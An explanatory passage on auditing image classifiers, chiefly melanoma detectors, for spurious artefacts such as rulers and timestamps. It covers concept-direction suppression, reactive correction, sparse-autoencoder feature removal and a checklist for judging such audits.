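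Erogullari and colleagues deliberately created a similar problem. They added a timestamp to 40 per cent of the portraits of blond people in a collection and 0.5 per cent of the others. They also added a white box to half of the pictures with a timestamp and a tenth of those without one. The heat map for the ordinary timestamp CAV also highlighted the box. Suppressing the CAV's direction slightly improved accuracy on pictures with a timestamp, but substantially reduced it on pictures without artefacts. Suppressing a direction from their method for reducing overlap worked well on both.

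To connect the label with the effect, an analyst can change the photograph and the component in the same experiment:

1. Paste a ruler into a photograph, and record the changes in the component's coefficient and the melanoma score.
2. Repeat this while holding the component at its original strength, by subtracting the increase from the activations.

Suppose the ruler raises the melanoma score by 8 points in the first step and by 2 in the second. The component then carries about three quarters of the ruler's effect. If the coefficient does not change when the ruler appears, the label is probably wrong. If the coefficient rises but the score stays the same, the component may represent rulers without affecting the diagnosis. Pasting in other objects of similar size and colour shows whether the effect is specific to rulers.

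### Harm to valid concepts

Removing a direction can also remove legitimate evidence. Bareeva and colleagues illustrate this with a horse classifier that has learned to rely on the hurdles in show-jumping photographs. Hurdles often have stripes, so suppressing the hurdle direction may also weaken the network's representation of stripes, which it needs to tell zebras from horses.

They measured such damage on ISIC 2019, using directions for band-aids, skin markings and reflections. The standard correction, P-ClArC, moves every image to the average position of artefact-free images along the artefact's direction:

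new activations = a − v(v · (a − average without the artefact))

Here v is the direction, scaled to length 1. The formula assumes that artefact-free images hardly vary along v, but pale skin and white patches also produced high scores along the reflection direction.

Bareeva and colleagues' alternative, reactive correction, suppresses a direction only under certain conditions. In the strictest version, a detector must find the artefact and the network must have predicted a diagnosis associated with it. A predicted zebra would therefore keep its stripes. The accuracy on images without these artefacts was:

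| Network | No correction | Always suppressed | Reactive correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 83.3% | 61.0% | 83.0% |
| VGG16 | 79.5% | 63.8% | 79.2% |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 85.3% | 51.5% | 84.4% |

For EfficientNet-B0, constant suppression also reduced the F1 score from 82.0 to 8.5 per cent. With eight diagnoses, these are roughly the results we would expect if the network gave every image the most common diagnosis. An analyst who checked only whether predictions changed might conclude that the network relied heavily on the artefacts, even though these images contained none. Analysts therefore need to run the same edit on images with and without the artefact.

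Reactive correction fails when an image contains an artefact but doesn't meet the conditions for correction. When Bareeva and colleagues added a reflection to every test image, constant suppression raised VGG16's accuracy from 20.1 to 56.8 per cent, while the strictest reactive version raised it only to 27.4 per cent.

Another way to limit the damage is to restrict the correction to one class. Dreyer, Pahde and colleagues added timestamps to photographs of tench, a fish, then suppressed the timestamp direction. Accuracy fell for classes that depend on related features, such as "digital clock" and "scoreboard". Their own method retrains the later layers while penalising the timestamp direction's effect on the "tench" score, and it preserved accuracy on the other classes. SpuFix also changes the logit of one class at a time, so removing a component for "horse" would leave the "zebra" logit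 unchanged.

### An artefact spread over several components

Even if editing a component has no effect, the network may still use the artefact, because other components may represent it too. Tests of SAEs therefore often remove many features at once. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks* (2024), for example, removes the 50 features most closely linked to an unwanted signal.

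*Ensembling Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes the usual score. The experimenters train a classifier to predict people's professions from a language model's activations, using data in which profession correlates with gender. They set the features associated with gender to zero, train the classifier again, and test it on balanced data:

score = (accuracy after removal − biased accuracy) / (accuracy with balanced training − biased accuracy)

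If these accuracies are 75, 60 and 90 per cent, the score is 0.5, so the removal recovered half of the accuracy lost to the bias. *Aligned Training* (2026) interprets a high score as evidence that the SAE has isolated the unwanted signal in separate features, so that removing them does not damage the target concept. The score requires labels for the unwanted signal, and it measures the whole group of features, not the accuracy of any one label.

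*Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders* (2025) forms the group from every feature whose average activation is higher by a fixed margin in images with the artefact than in images without it, and tries several margins. In an audit with NMF, the analyst could rank components by their AUROC within each diagnosis and remove them one after another. After each removal, they would record how much a pasted ruler still changes the melanoma score and how accurate the network is on images without rulers. For comparison, they would also remove the same number of random components.

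Even removing the whole group may not be enough, because a network can have several shortcuts. *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (2023) found that methods for reducing reliance on one shortcut can increase reliance on others, so a corrected network needs testing for other artefacts. The test images should also vary in the size and position of the object, because *Corner Cases* (Fatima et al., 2025) found that most models rely heavily on the background when the object is small and far from the centre. A test that uses only large, centred lesions could therefore underestimate the influence of a ruler at the edge.

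### A checklist for judging an audit

- **Examples:** The report shows images that nobody used to fit or label the component, including some that activate it weakly.
- **Annotations:** It gives the AUROC within each diagnosis, and the share of strongly activating images that really contain the artefact.
- **Direction:** It compares the component with the average effect of adding the artefact to images, and shows how the other components score on the same comparison.
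- **Artefact alone:** It includes photographs of the artefact without a lesion, alongside matching photographs without the artefact.
- **Intervention:** It reports the effect of removing the component on images with and without the artefact, and compares this with removing random components.
- **Link to the label:** It shows that adding the artefact activates the component, and that holding the component constant reduces the effect on the diagnosis.
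- **Negative results:** If the analysts found no artefact, they also pasted likely artefacts into images and measured whether the diagnosis changed.
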